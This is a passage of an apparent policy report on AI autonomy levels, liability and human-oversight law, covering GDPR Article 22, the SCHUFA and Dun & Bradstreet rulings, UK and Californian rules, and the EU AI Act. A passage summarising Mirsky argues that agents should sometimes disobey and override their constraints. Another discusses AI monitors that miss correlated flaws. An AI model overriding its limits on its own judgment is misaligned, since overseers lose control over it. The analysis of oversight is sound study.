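Canada's federal government sets how much autonomy a decision system may have according to the stakes. Under the Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, an agency completes a questionnaire about a planned system, and the score places the system at one of four impact levels. These range from Level I, for decisions that have little effect and are easily reversed, to Level IV, for decisions with very serious and irreversible effects. The software may decide without direct human involvement at Levels I and II, but a human must make the final decision at Levels III and IV. Duties to explain decisions and consult outside experts also increase with the level.

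Unlike autonomy scales, the Canadian scale would not give the same level to a program that refuses parking permits and one that refuses asylum just because both act alone. It still relies on self-assessment, since the agency that wants the system answers the questions. Requiring a person to make the final decision also helps only if that person reviews the case well. Michigan's fraud accusations would presumably have scored high on the Canadian scale, yet many were wrong even after a person had reviewed them.

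The American Medical Association (AMA) sorts medical software into three classes by how much of a doctor's work it does. These classes are part of the code set that American doctors use to bill for their services. Assistive software detects something relevant, such as a suspicious area on a scan. Augmentative software also analyses or measures it. In both cases a doctor must interpret the result. Autonomous software reaches a clinical conclusion without a doctor being involved at the time. An early example, which US regulators authorised in 2018, checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease.

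"Autonomous" here means that the machine interprets the data by itself, not necessarily that it acts by itself, so a doctor can still be in the loop. The AMA divides the class into three grades. In the first, the software offers a diagnosis or treatment options and a doctor must act on them. In the second, it starts to act but alerts the doctor, who can override it. In the third, it acts unless a doctor contests it.

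The AMA's policy is that developers of autonomous clinical systems are best placed to manage liability for system failures and misdiagnoses, and must accept it, for instance by carrying insurance. The policy is not law, and the AMA represents doctors, who would otherwise be likely defendants. Its reasoning is sound when no doctor looks at the image, but less clearly so at the first grade, where the software makes the diagnosis, a doctor decides to treat, and both the developer and the doctor may have been careless.

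Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from a European think tank, extends the idea to AI agents, which are programs that plan and carry out actions for a user without constant supervision. It proposes five levels, based on how general the agent's work is, who decides when and how it acts, and which outside tools and environments it can reach. The user is largely liable at Levels 1 and 2, and liability moves towards developers as the user loses control. The company that trained the model and the one that connected it to its tools both count as developers. They would often be jointly responsible, so a victim would not have to find out which was at fault. Strict liability might be appropriate at Level 5.

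The brief's summary has responsibility starting to shift at Level 3, but its main text puts Level 3 among the levels where the user is in charge. The brief also presents British vehicle law as a system of levels, although Parliament chose a single threshold at which a driver becomes a user-in-charge. That law is a good precedent for moving liability when a person's role changes, but it doesn't show that a five-step scale would work.

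Interface argues that if higher autonomy levels brought more liability, developers would have a reason to build in control points, such as user approval for payments. But the easiest way to do this would be to make the user click "approve" before every step. The agent's level would fall and the user would take on the liability, even if she stopped reading the requests after the first twenty, so the design would make her a moral crumple zone.

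### What an agent can do and what it may do

Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang take another approach in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), naming each level after the user's role. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, illustrate the five roles with examples from public offices:

| Level | User's role | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | An official asks for the relevant rules, and the agent finds and summarises them |
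| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a permit assessment, and the official edits it |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans a review and asks which statutes to prioritise |
| 4 | Approver | The agent prepares a case file and waits for approval before changing the record |
| 5 | Observer | The agent runs compliance checks, and a supervisor looks at the exceptions |

The same level number can mean different things on different scales. A Level 4 car doesn't need a human to take over, but Feng's Level 4 agent must wait for permission before it does anything consequential. Mirsky (2025) adapts the vehicle levels to artificial agents in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, where the Level 4 example is a warehouse robot that runs continuously unless a supervisor overrides it. A contract or statute that referred to "a Level 4 agent" without naming the scale would leave unclear whether anyone had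 to approve the agent's actions.

Mirsky also argues that agents should sometimes disobey. A guide dog refuses to walk into traffic, and the warehouse robot might break through its fence to carry explosives away from a fire. Some disobedience is plainly desirable, but it makes an agent's autonomy level less useful to a lawyer. If designers let an agent override its constraints in an emergency, its level no longer sets a firm limit on what it will do.

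A single number can also mix up ability and permission. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, use two scales, one for what an agent can do and one for what its organisation allows. They compare this to an employee who could perform a task alone but still needs a manager's approval. The agent's capability sets the upper limit for the permitted level. Reviewers then consider how serious a mistake would be and whether someone could reverse it. They lower the permitted level until the risk is acceptable. If the risk is still too high at the lowest level, the organisation should redesign the system before using it.

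The authors work at the oil company ExxonMobil and describe two of its systems. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could do this unsupervised, at the fourth of five levels, but the company keeps it at the third, where a human approves consequential repairs. A bad repair could corrupt other data. The other system helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could carry out tasks under supervision, but the company only lets it give advice, partly because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well. These examples show that a company can use the method, but they don't show that ExxonMobil chose the right levels, because the paper doesn't compare results at different levels.

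Safin and Balta separate an agent's autonomy from its reach, meaning what it can see and change. An agent that scans new legislation all day and posts summaries has high autonomy but can't change anything important, while one that changes official records only when someone tells it to has low autonomy but could do far more damage. A scale that measures only autonomy would rank the first agent above the second. They also point out that approval doesn't make an action reversible, so a payment is just as hard to recover after a human has approved it.

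An organisation can also have one AI agent check another's work. Ghanem (2026) explains in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* why this may protect less than it seems to. Suppose one model writes code with a serious flaw in 10 per cent of tasks, and a second model misses 20 per cent of such flaws. If their failures were independent, 2 per cent of tasks would end with an undetected flaw. Now suppose neither model fails on the easier half of the tasks, but on the harder half the first writes seriously flawed code 20 per cent of the time and the second misses 40 per cent of those flaws. The average failure rates are unchanged, but 4 per cent of tasks end with an undetected flaw.

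In general, the rate of undetected flaws is the product of the two average failure rates plus their covariance, which measures how much the models tend to fail on the same tasks. Models with similar training data are likely to share weaknesses. A human who sees the machine's verdict before forming her own view isn't independent of the machine either.

Ghanem would set the autonomy level for each kind of action according to its consequences, reversibility and urgency, how easily someone can verify it, and how exposed it is to attackers. He doesn't conclude that a person should check everything. In a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, systems working without human help found 54 of 63 planted software vulnerabilities.

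### What incident records can show

If autonomy levels are to guide liability, it would help to know at which levels harm occurs. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, assembled 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases and had AI models label them. One label records whether a human was in, on or out of the loop, with a fourth level, "human support", for cases where a person used the system as a tool. Under the coding scheme, the person harmed never counts as the human in the loop, and a rule that automatically rejects everyone below a threshold counts as out of the loop, even though a human chose the threshold.

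The paper does not report how many of the incidents fall into each level. It examines whether companies had warned investors about the risks, using the 1,901 incidents for which it could compare a company's securities filings before and after the event. In half of them, the company disclosed that type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next filing. The researchers released the involvement labels in their dataset, but they report agreement between coders only for other labels.

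Even a full count would be weak evidence of which level is safest. Five companies account for 76 per cent of the 1,901 incidents, and the databases depend on what journalists report. More importantly, nobody knows how many decisions systems make at each level without incident. If most recorded harm came from systems with no human in the loop, those systems could be more dangerous, or they could simply make most of the decisions.

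*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) handles this limitation well. It sorts 695 incidents involving agents into low and high autonomy, then compares how the same kind of failure unfolded at each level and what the people involved could still understand, control or repair. It draws no conclusion from the number of incidents in each group. The comparison may show what a person would need to prevent harm, though it can't show how often oversight prevents it.

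### Where the comparison with cars breaks down

The first difference between agents and cars is how often their autonomy level changes. A car changes level when the driver switches features, but it has only a few, and an investigator can list them. An agent's level may change with every action. An agent handling a loan application might read bank statements unsupervised, ask an employee which missing documents to request, and wait for her approval before sending a refusal. On Feng's scale, these actions are at Levels 5, 3 and 4, respectively.

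Designers deliberately build in points where an AI agent stops for a human. Safin and Balta distinguish "checkpoints", where the agent always stops, from "escalation", where it stops because it judges that it should not continue alone. After something goes wrong, it is therefore useful to know which permission applied to the harmful action. This requires a record of every action and approval, and Interface recommends making such logs mandatory.

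The second difference is that users can often set the level themselves. A driver can switch on a Level 3 feature but can't turn it into Level 4, whereas users of an agent may be able to switch off its requests for approval, leaving them with less control over what it does next. If less control always meant less liability, users could escape responsibility by choosing not to supervise. Interface recognises this danger and says users should remain responsible for taking care when they choose, deploy and oversee an agent.

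Zheng and colleagues go further and hold the deployer accountable for the result when it grants an agent full authority, whereas at the top of Interface's scale responsibility moves towards the developer. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because ExxonMobil is writing rules for its own staff and Interface is mainly concerned with users who have little influence over a product. A company chooses to take the risk when it removes the approval step from an agent it bought, but a consumer has not made that choice if the agent never offered an approval step.

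Finally, no regulator assigns an agent's level. In Britain, the government must authorise a self-driving car before its driver can be relieved of her legal responsibilities, so she doesn't have to judge whether the car is safe. Interface acknowledges that agents have no equivalent, and suggests that the most autonomous ones might need authorisation for some high-risk uses. Such authorisation would be difficult to administer, since researchers don't yet have reliable tests of agent autonomy and an agent's capabilities can change when its user connects a new tool. Regulating particular actions would probably be easier, for example by requiring a human to approve any payment above a certain amount, whatever the agent's level.

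## When the law treats a decision as automated

A rule requiring human approval works only if the law also defines what counts as approval. Data protection law has faced this problem for years, because one set of its rights and restrictions applies in full to "solely automated" decisions, in which no person is meaningfully involved, and not at all to other decisions. An organisation that wants to avoid these rules can therefore add an employee to the process without changing its software.

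### Article 22, element by element

In the European Union, Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. The CJEU treats this right as a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can breach it even if the person affected never objects. The article applies only if there is a decision, the decision rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

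The GDPR doesn't define "decision", and the CJEU reads the word broadly, though it still has limits. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, applies similar wording. Its *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), on automated decision-making (ADM), gives the example of a business that accepts some payment cards and rejects others. The software doesn't make a decision in this case, because it only applies a choice of cards that a human made in advance. A lettings platform that analyses someone's rental history and behaviour and then blocks the lease does make a decision, because its system evaluates a person.

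"Solely" is the difficult element because Article 22 does not specify how much human involvement takes a decision outside it. Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities endorsed in 2018 require more than a token gesture. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. Under the guidelines, an organisation also cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating" human involvement. The guidelines don't bind courts, though the CJEU has cited them on other points.

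Legal effects include losing a benefit, a visa or a licence. The GDPR's examples of similarly significant effects are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. The ICO thinks an automatic freeze on a bank account could also qualify, but a video service's recommendations typically would not. A favourable decision can count too, although the definition in Britain's parallel rules for the police, *Automated individual decision-making*, refers to an "adverse" legal effect.

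A decision that meets all three conditions is unlawful unless one of these exceptions applies:

- it is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards;
- the person has explicitly consented.

Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. It may base automated decisions on sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin, only with explicit consent or for a substantial public interest grounded in law. It must also tell people that it uses automated decision-making and give them "meaningful information about the logic involved".

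The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 of the GDPR in November 2025, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. It would rewrite the prohibition as a list of cases in which solely automated decisions are allowed. It would also clarify that such a decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have taken it. The package then split into an AI half and a GDPR half. The Council adopted the AI half, which does not amend Article 22, on 29 June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. The GDPR half was moving more slowly. The Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), dated 21 May, is a compromise text for delegations to discuss, and in June Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) described the two halves as having diverged sharply.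 Article 22 keeps its original wording unless Parliament and the Council also adopt the GDPR half.

### How a score became a decision

OQ, the loan applicant in the SCHUFA case, lost her complaint to Hesse's data protection authority in 2020. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether a score produced by an agency's software is itself an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on it.

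If the banks decided, as SCHUFA maintained, the score was only preparation, and Article 22 could apply, if at all, to whatever happened at the bank. The CJEU disagreed, taking the three conditions in turn:

1. "Decision" is broad enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness.
2. Software alone produced that result, so it was solely automated.
3. An insufficient score led banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases, so the score affected the applicant significantly, at the very least.

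Once the score counts as the decision, human involvement at the bank no longer matters, because it comes after the decision. The Court never examined what loan officers did with the scores.

The Court's main reason was that OQ would otherwise have been left unprotected. If the law had treated only the bank as making a decision, SCHUFA would not have owed her an explanation of the score, and the bank could not have given her one. Both companies could have avoided the rules by splitting the work between them.

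The CJEU did not set a threshold for how strongly a bank must draw on a score for the score to count as an automated decision. That wording comes from the Wiesbaden court's question. The CJEU also wrote of a score that "plays a determining role", and it is unclear whether this means the same thing. According to a commentary in Verfassungsblog (2023), it was less clear that a score can be a decision than that the other conditions held, and the Court relied on the referring court's description of how banks behave. A lender that refuses 70 per cent of applicants with low scores can't tell from the judgment whether it draws on the scores strongly enough.

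The test is practical because nobody needs to watch the reviewers. It depends only on how the score affects applicants, and near-total agreement between low scores and refusals is good evidence of that effect. The drawback is that an accurate score still falls under Article 22 even when a diligent officer studies every file and agrees with it.

The reasoning also fits best where one company calculates the score and another uses it. A bank that calculates its own scores has the factors and weights, so the gap that worried the Court does not arise. A court might still extend the test to such a bank, but it would have less reason to, and the case would more likely depend on how the bank's employee worked.

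A score that only selects people for closer examination is a different case. In advice on Article 22, the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024), accepted that agencies don't need specific legislation to select cases by automated risk assessment, if a person then assesses each case with "meaningful human intervention". The agencies must also investigate and deal with the risk of discrimination beforehand. This is compatible with *SCHUFA* as long as being selected doesn't settle the outcome. If investigators penalised nearly everyone the system selected, the agency would be in much the same position as OQ's bank.

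The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether a German statute on scoring authorised what SCHUFA did, so it did not hold that SCHUFA had broken the law. The Wiesbaden court had serious doubts, because the statute regulates how businesses use scores, not how agencies produce them. Without valid authorisation, SCHUFA would automatically breach the prohibition.

### The right to an explanation

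A later Austrian case clarified what OQ could demand from SCHUFA. A mobile phone operator refused a woman, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic behind the assessment. The agency pleaded trade secrecy and told her little more than her score and that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The Vienna court that heard her case saw clear indications that this information was wrong, because it showed her to have very good credit.

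That court appointed an expert, who thought CK needed the mathematical formula, her value for each factor, the intervals within which different data get the same value, and a list of other scores the agency had produced by the same rule over the surrounding year. The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) confirmed that people have a genuine right to an explanation of how the mechanism worked and of the result in their own case. But it held that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would satisfy that right, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. However complex the system is, the agency must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how.

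The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell someone how far different data would have changed the result. For instance, an agency might say that CK would have passed had she lived at her address for two more years. This is easy to understand and gives her something to check. But many different changes might have changed the result, and the agency chooses which to mention. The explanation also doesn't tell her whether her address should have mattered.

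The CJEU held that a company can't refuse access simply by claiming a trade secret. It must give the allegedly protected information to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian provision that generally excluded access where it would reveal a trade secret was therefore incompatible with the GDPR. Together, the two judgments rule out most of SCHUFA's original reply to OQ, but the right they give her applies only if there is an automated decision.

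### Britain replaces the prohibition

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, then rewrote Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* reports that the new Articles 22A to 22D took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. The new articles remove the general prohibition, which the regulator describes as a change "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*).

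Each of the four articles does a separate job:

- Article 22A contains the definition. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling.
- Article 22B restricts automated decisions that use sensitive data, which still need explicit consent or a substantial public interest. Organisations also can't rely on "recognised legitimate interests", a list of purposes that the law approves in advance.
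- Article 22C requires safeguards for every other significant automated decision too. The organisation must inform people about the decision and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it.
- Article 22D lets the Secretary of State make further regulations, including on which cases do or do not count as meaningful human involvement.

A government could therefore tighten or loosen the central test without a new Act.

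The ICO's draft guidance of March 2026 gives five criteria for meaningful involvement. A human should review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome, be able to influence it, have the authority to change it, understand the system's logic and limitations, and take into account the data and factors behind the decision. The ICO applies these criteria to each decision separately, so spot checks are not enough. Designing the system or entering the data doesn't count as meaningful involvement, because neither gives a person real influence over the particular decision.

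The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) distinguishes "human involvement" from "human intervention". Human involvement happens before a decision takes effect and determines whether the rules apply. Human intervention is a review that someone requests after an automated decision has been made. The organisation must respond within a month, or three if the request is complex. The ICO says that if reviewers often reverse decisions at this stage, the system itself may have a problem.

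The guidance is still provisional. The ICO published it for consultation, and in November 2026 its *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the ICO's AI and automated decision-making guidance as forthcoming.

### California's narrower definition

California's privacy agency has added rules on "automated decisionmaking technology" to the state's consumer privacy law. They took effect in January 2026, and businesses already using such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. Significant decisions are those about lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. Businesses must notify people before using the technology for these decisions, explain on request how they used it, and generally let people opt out. They need not offer the opt-out if people can appeal to a human with authority to overturn the decision.

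The rules cover technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making. Technology substantially replaces it when the business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. A human counts as involved only if they know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision.

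An earlier draft would also have covered technology whose output was a key factor in a human's decision, which would have brought California close to *SCHUFA*. The agency dropped that provision after businesses objected, so the rules do not cover a score that a human relies on heavily but thoughtfully. Much of OQ's case would have fallen outside the rules anyway, because the state's privacy law exempts data already covered by federal credit-reporting and financial privacy laws.

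### One reviewer, several tests

The EU guidelines, the British draft and the Californian rules ask for similar things from a reviewer.

| | EU guidelines | UK draft guidance | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | To change the decision | To alter the decision | To make or change the decision |
| Knowledge | Competence to change it | Training in the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks | How to interpret and use the output |
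| Time | No minimum | No minimum, but every case, before the decision takes effect | No minimum |
| Other evidence | All the relevant data | The data and factors behind the decision | Any other relevant information |

In an invented example, a bank's own software scores loan applicants and recommends approval or refusal. An employee accepts the recommendation 98 per cent of the time and spends an average of 40 seconds on each application. In a seven-hour day, she would get through 630 applications and overrule the software in about 13.

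She meets the authority requirement in all three tests, provided the bank lets her 13 decisions stand. The numbers don't show whether she has the required knowledge, because a well-trained reviewer and one who had a half-hour introduction could both produce them. The bank would need training records to show how well she was trained.

Forty seconds breaks no rule by itself, since none of the three sets a minimum. It matters because she can read a summary page in that time, but can't go through six months of bank statements or telephone the applicant. Forty seconds is also an average, which may cover two quite different kinds of review. If she spends ten seconds on nine cases out of ten, she has more than five minutes for each of the rest. Because the ICO looks at each decision separately, it might then find that about 63 of her decisions a day are human and 567 are automated.

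The result probably depends on whether the reviewer uses evidence besides the score. If her screen shows only the score and two buttons, she fails everywhere. If it also shows the applicant's file and she reads the relevant parts, she could pass everywhere, although a regulator would need some evidence that she does this in 40 seconds.

If a court applied *SCHUFA* to a bank's own scores, it would have to calculate how often low scorers were refused, because the CJEU's phrase "almost all cases" described only what happened to people with insufficient scores. The reviewer's overall agreement rate of 98 per cent is compatible with different refusal rates for that group. Suppose that 100 of the 630 applicants have low scores. If the reviewer uses all 13 of her overrides to lend to low scorers, 13 per cent of them get a loan despite the score, and it is debatable whether the score determines the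 outcome for the group. If she uses all 13 to refuse people whom the software would have accepted, every low scorer is refused and the score is plainly decisive for them.

So neither number settles whether the decisions are automated. They would, however, give a regulator good reason to ask what was on her screen.

### The incentive to add a nominal reviewer

If regulators accept that the reviewer's involvement keeps the decision from being automated, a bank in the EU no longer needs one of the three exceptions, and it doesn't have to explain the logic or provide human intervention on request. An applicant whose file a reviewer glanced at for ten seconds then has fewer rights than one whose file nobody opened. The first applicant can still see the data the bank holds about her, but the right to an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet* applies only to automated decisions.

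An employer can have a reviewer in name only without intending to evade the law. When the ICO examined automated recruitment in Britain, most employers believed that their tools only supported decisions, because hiring managers looked at the scores and selected candidates themselves. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* found that in practice employers were using the tools to make solely automated decisions. Managers with large numbers of applications looked closely at the highest scorers and were unlikely to look at the rest. Even an employer that trains its managers to review everyone, as in one of the ICO's case studies, can end up with rubber-stamped rejections.

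In that case study the software marks candidates red, amber or green, and the manager studies the greens but only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though a human clicked the button. It says employers can either involve a person meaningfully in the decision about every candidate, or accept that they are automating and apply the safeguards. This is sensible, since the people most likely to need protection are the ones the manager barely looked at. But the rule is hard to enforce without records of how long managers spent and what they opened, and the guidance says only that organisations "should" keep a record of the human's part.

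Courts have also examined whether human review is more than a formality. Uber told the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that humans reviewed its decisions about drivers, but the court found on the facts that these reviews were only a symbolic act, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). The court also refused to let Uber use trade secrecy to withhold information relevant to explaining the decisions.

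In August 2026 the Dutch regulator fined Uber €824,990,000. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, concerned incidents between 2018 and 2022. Uber's systems had automatically suspended drivers on suspicion of fraud, and suspended or permanently removed drivers for low customer ratings. Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that Uber called the fine disproportionate and said its policies include human reviews. The company has appealed.

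The size of the fine shows what an organisation risks by automating openly, but the decision doesn't help define a nominal reviewer. *Automated decisions* (2026), by the CNIL, the French regulator that received the complaint, explains that the Dutch authority relied on the "complete absence of human intervention". A company reading only this decision might conclude that it should hire someone to approve automated decisions without reviewing them. The Amsterdam judgment is the better guide to how the law would treat that arrangement.

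Britain's reform weakens the incentive in another way, by making open automation lawful and fairly cheap. The invented bank, with its 630 applications a day, would need 105 hours of staff time to give each one a real ten-minute review, while the 40-second reviewer takes seven. If the bank instead automates and applies the safeguards, and ten of the 100 low scorers ask for a half-hour review, the reviews take five hours. The bank must also explain its decisions, which adds some cost, but a nominal reviewer is no longer clearly cheaper. No human would look at the other 90 low scorers' cases, and whether that is a loss depends on how much a hurried reviewer would have noticed.

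## The legal duty to provide effective oversight

An organisation can avoid some duties under data protection law by showing that a person took part in the decision. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems whether software or a person makes the final decision. These systems include software that scores credit applicants, screens job candidates or assesses benefit claims, and safety components of regulated products such as medical devices. Cars are largely outside these rules because the EU regulates them through vehicle approval law.

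### What the provider must build in

The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text as amended to July 2026, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. It must also be proportionate to the system's risks, context and "level of autonomy", although the AI Act contains no scale of autonomy levels.

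The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. A company that sells credit-scoring software might program it to show which factors lowered a score. It might also instruct the bank to have a trained employee check every refusal. Either way, the system must reach the deployer in a form that enables the overseer, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

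1. understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for malfunctions;
2. remain aware of automation bias;
3. interpret the output correctly;
4. decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
5. intervene in its operation, or stop it in a safe state.

Article 14 doesn't oblige the overseer to do any of this. It also requires less on automation bias than one might expect, because a person can be aware of the tendency and still give in to it. A provider could meet the literal wording of the second item with an on-screen warning.

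The fourth item gives the overseer more power than a stop button would, since an employee who can override a refusal can grant the loan. But the "or" in "disregard, override or reverse" makes it unclear whether a provider must make all three possible.

### Two people for a face in the crowd

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification systems, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with a database. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

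"Separately" matters a great deal here because a second check adds little if both checkers, whether people or AI agents, tend to make the same mistakes. A second reviewer who sees the first one's verdict and always follows it adds nothing.

The rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, and these are the fields where a false match can do the most damage. When police search recorded footage, they still may not base a decision with an adverse legal effect solely on the system's output. This again raises the question of how much a human must contribute for a decision not to be based "solely" on that output.

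### What the deployer must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk of the kind the Act defines. Employers must tell workers before using the system on them.

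A deployer must also inform people when a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers uses such as hiring and credit, makes or helps make decisions about them. An applicant gets the same notice whether a reviewer looked at their file briefly or not at all.

It is less clear who would have had these duties in the SCHUFA case. If a bank runs scoring software it bought, the bank is the deployer and one of its employees can be the overseer. If the bank only buys a finished score, SCHUFA is arguably both provider and deployer, since it runs the system itself. The overseer would then work at SCHUFA and have no power to grant the loan.

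The Act also treats a financial institution as having fulfilled the monitoring duty if it complies with the governance rules in EU financial services law. This avoids duplicate paperwork, but the applicant benefits only if those rules cover the quality of an employee's review.

### When the duties start

None of these oversight duties applied in late 2026. They were due to start on 2 August of that year, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the AI half of the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The regulation gives late technical standards and late appointment of national authorities as the main reasons.

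Many existing systems will have more time to comply, or may never have to. If a provider has lawfully put one unit of a model on the EU market before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model under the old rules as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private employer could therefore keep using a hiring tool that first went on sale in November 2027 without ever coming under Article 14 or 26. Whether a system stays exempt will depend largely on which software updates count as a significant design change.

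The same regulation weakened a general duty to ensure that staff understand AI. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support "AI literacy", but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Article 26 sets a stricter standard for overseers, who must have the necessary competence.

### The unfinished standard

The Act leaves technical detail to CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies. A provider doesn't have to follow their standards but has a strong incentive to. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission will review each standard and, if it reflects the law accurately, submit it for reference in the EU's Official Journal. If a provider follows that standard, its system is then presumed to comply.

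The standards are behind schedule, so in October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted exceptional measures to have them ready by the last quarter of 2026, including a small group to finish six of the most delayed drafts. In July 2026, CEN and CENELEC announced the first standard to appear, which covers quality management (*EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026).

The draft human oversight standard became public in August 2026. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) divides oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention triggered by an alert, and continuous monitoring. It has separate requirements for disregarding an output, overriding it, reversing it and bringing the system to a safe state, which would help clarify the ambiguous "or" in Article 14. It also covers testing for automation bias, overloaded overseers, the time available to react, and ways to keep biometric reviewers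 independent of each other.

One clause covers cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, which is realistic for software that acts in milliseconds. However, a person who reviews decisions afterwards is out of the loop when the harm occurs. Their review may prevent later mistakes if someone acts on the findings.

DIN took comments on the draft standard until 7 October, which left less than three months to address them before the end-of-year target. Meanwhile, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has issued a practical guide to Article 14. A finished standard would mainly help providers. A bank would still have to judge whether its employee has enough training and authority, although the Commission is due to issue guidelines on Article 26.

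### How to test whether oversight is effective

Article 14 requires that people can "effectively" oversee a system, but doesn't specify what share of errors an overseer should catch, how many correct outputs she may overrule, or how long she should have for each case. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to test compliance.

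The quicker way is to use a checklist. An auditor would confirm that someone has told the overseer about automation bias, that she has had adequate training, and that there is a stop button. The list could grow without limit, since auditors could add items on her skills, her shift length and much else. Ineffective oversight can also pass. The hypothetical bank employee who spends 40 seconds on each loan application could meet all three requirements after a morning's training.

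The alternative is to measure what overseers do. Researchers would watch them monitor the system for a set period and record whether they notice bad outputs, intervene when necessary and correct them accurately. An experiment could also compare interfaces or working conditions. This produces real evidence, but it takes expertise and money, and the results may not carry over to another workplace. It is also unclear whether a company should repeat the test after every software update or change of staff.

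Suppose the bank gives its employee 120 test files, including 20 that the software has judged wrongly. She corrects 12 of the 20 and wrongly overrules one of the other 100. Her measured catch rate is 60 per cent, but with so few flawed files the true rate could plausibly be from about 36 to 81 per cent. With 200 flawed files and the same catch rate, the range would narrow to roughly 53 to 67 per cent, but the test would take much longer.

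Even her exact catch rate would not be enough to judge whether she is effective. If the software is wrong in 2 per cent of real cases, 1,000 applications contain 20 errors. She would correct 12 of them and introduce about ten new ones, leaving 18, so the bank would have paid for a review that barely reduced the number of errors. If the software were wrong in 20 per cent of cases, the same employee would cut 200 errors to about 88. A single pass mark for overseers would therefore make little sense unless it accounted for how often the system fails and how serious each kind of mistake is.

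In that example, someone also has to know which 20 files are wrong. Langer and colleagues point out that there is often no agreed answer, for instance because some definitions of fairness can't all be satisfied at once. They suggest combining the methods by running an experiment when a checklist gives no clear result. This is sensible, but a clear result can still be wrong, so regulators would probably also need to test some of the systems that pass the checklist.

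They also warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, since a company can always argue afterwards that it did the best it could. Small firms, on the other hand, may avoid useful systems because they can't tell what the law requires.

Neither method covers everything that helps a person notice a mistake. Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that Article 14 concentrates on one overseer and one system, whereas professionals build their judgement by talking to colleagues, developers and the people their decisions affect. A high-confidence score may discourage a doctor or a judge from asking a colleague for a second opinion. Article 26 requires "support" for overseers. A regulator could read this to include time for such conversations, but the text does not compel that reading.

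A company that breaches the duties can be fined, but the Act does not specify who must compensate the person harmed. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 but abandoned it in 2025 (Mayrhofer, 2025, *Enterprise Liability for Human-AI-Decisions*). Compensation therefore depends mostly on national law and the revised product liability rules.

### Denials that only a clinician may make

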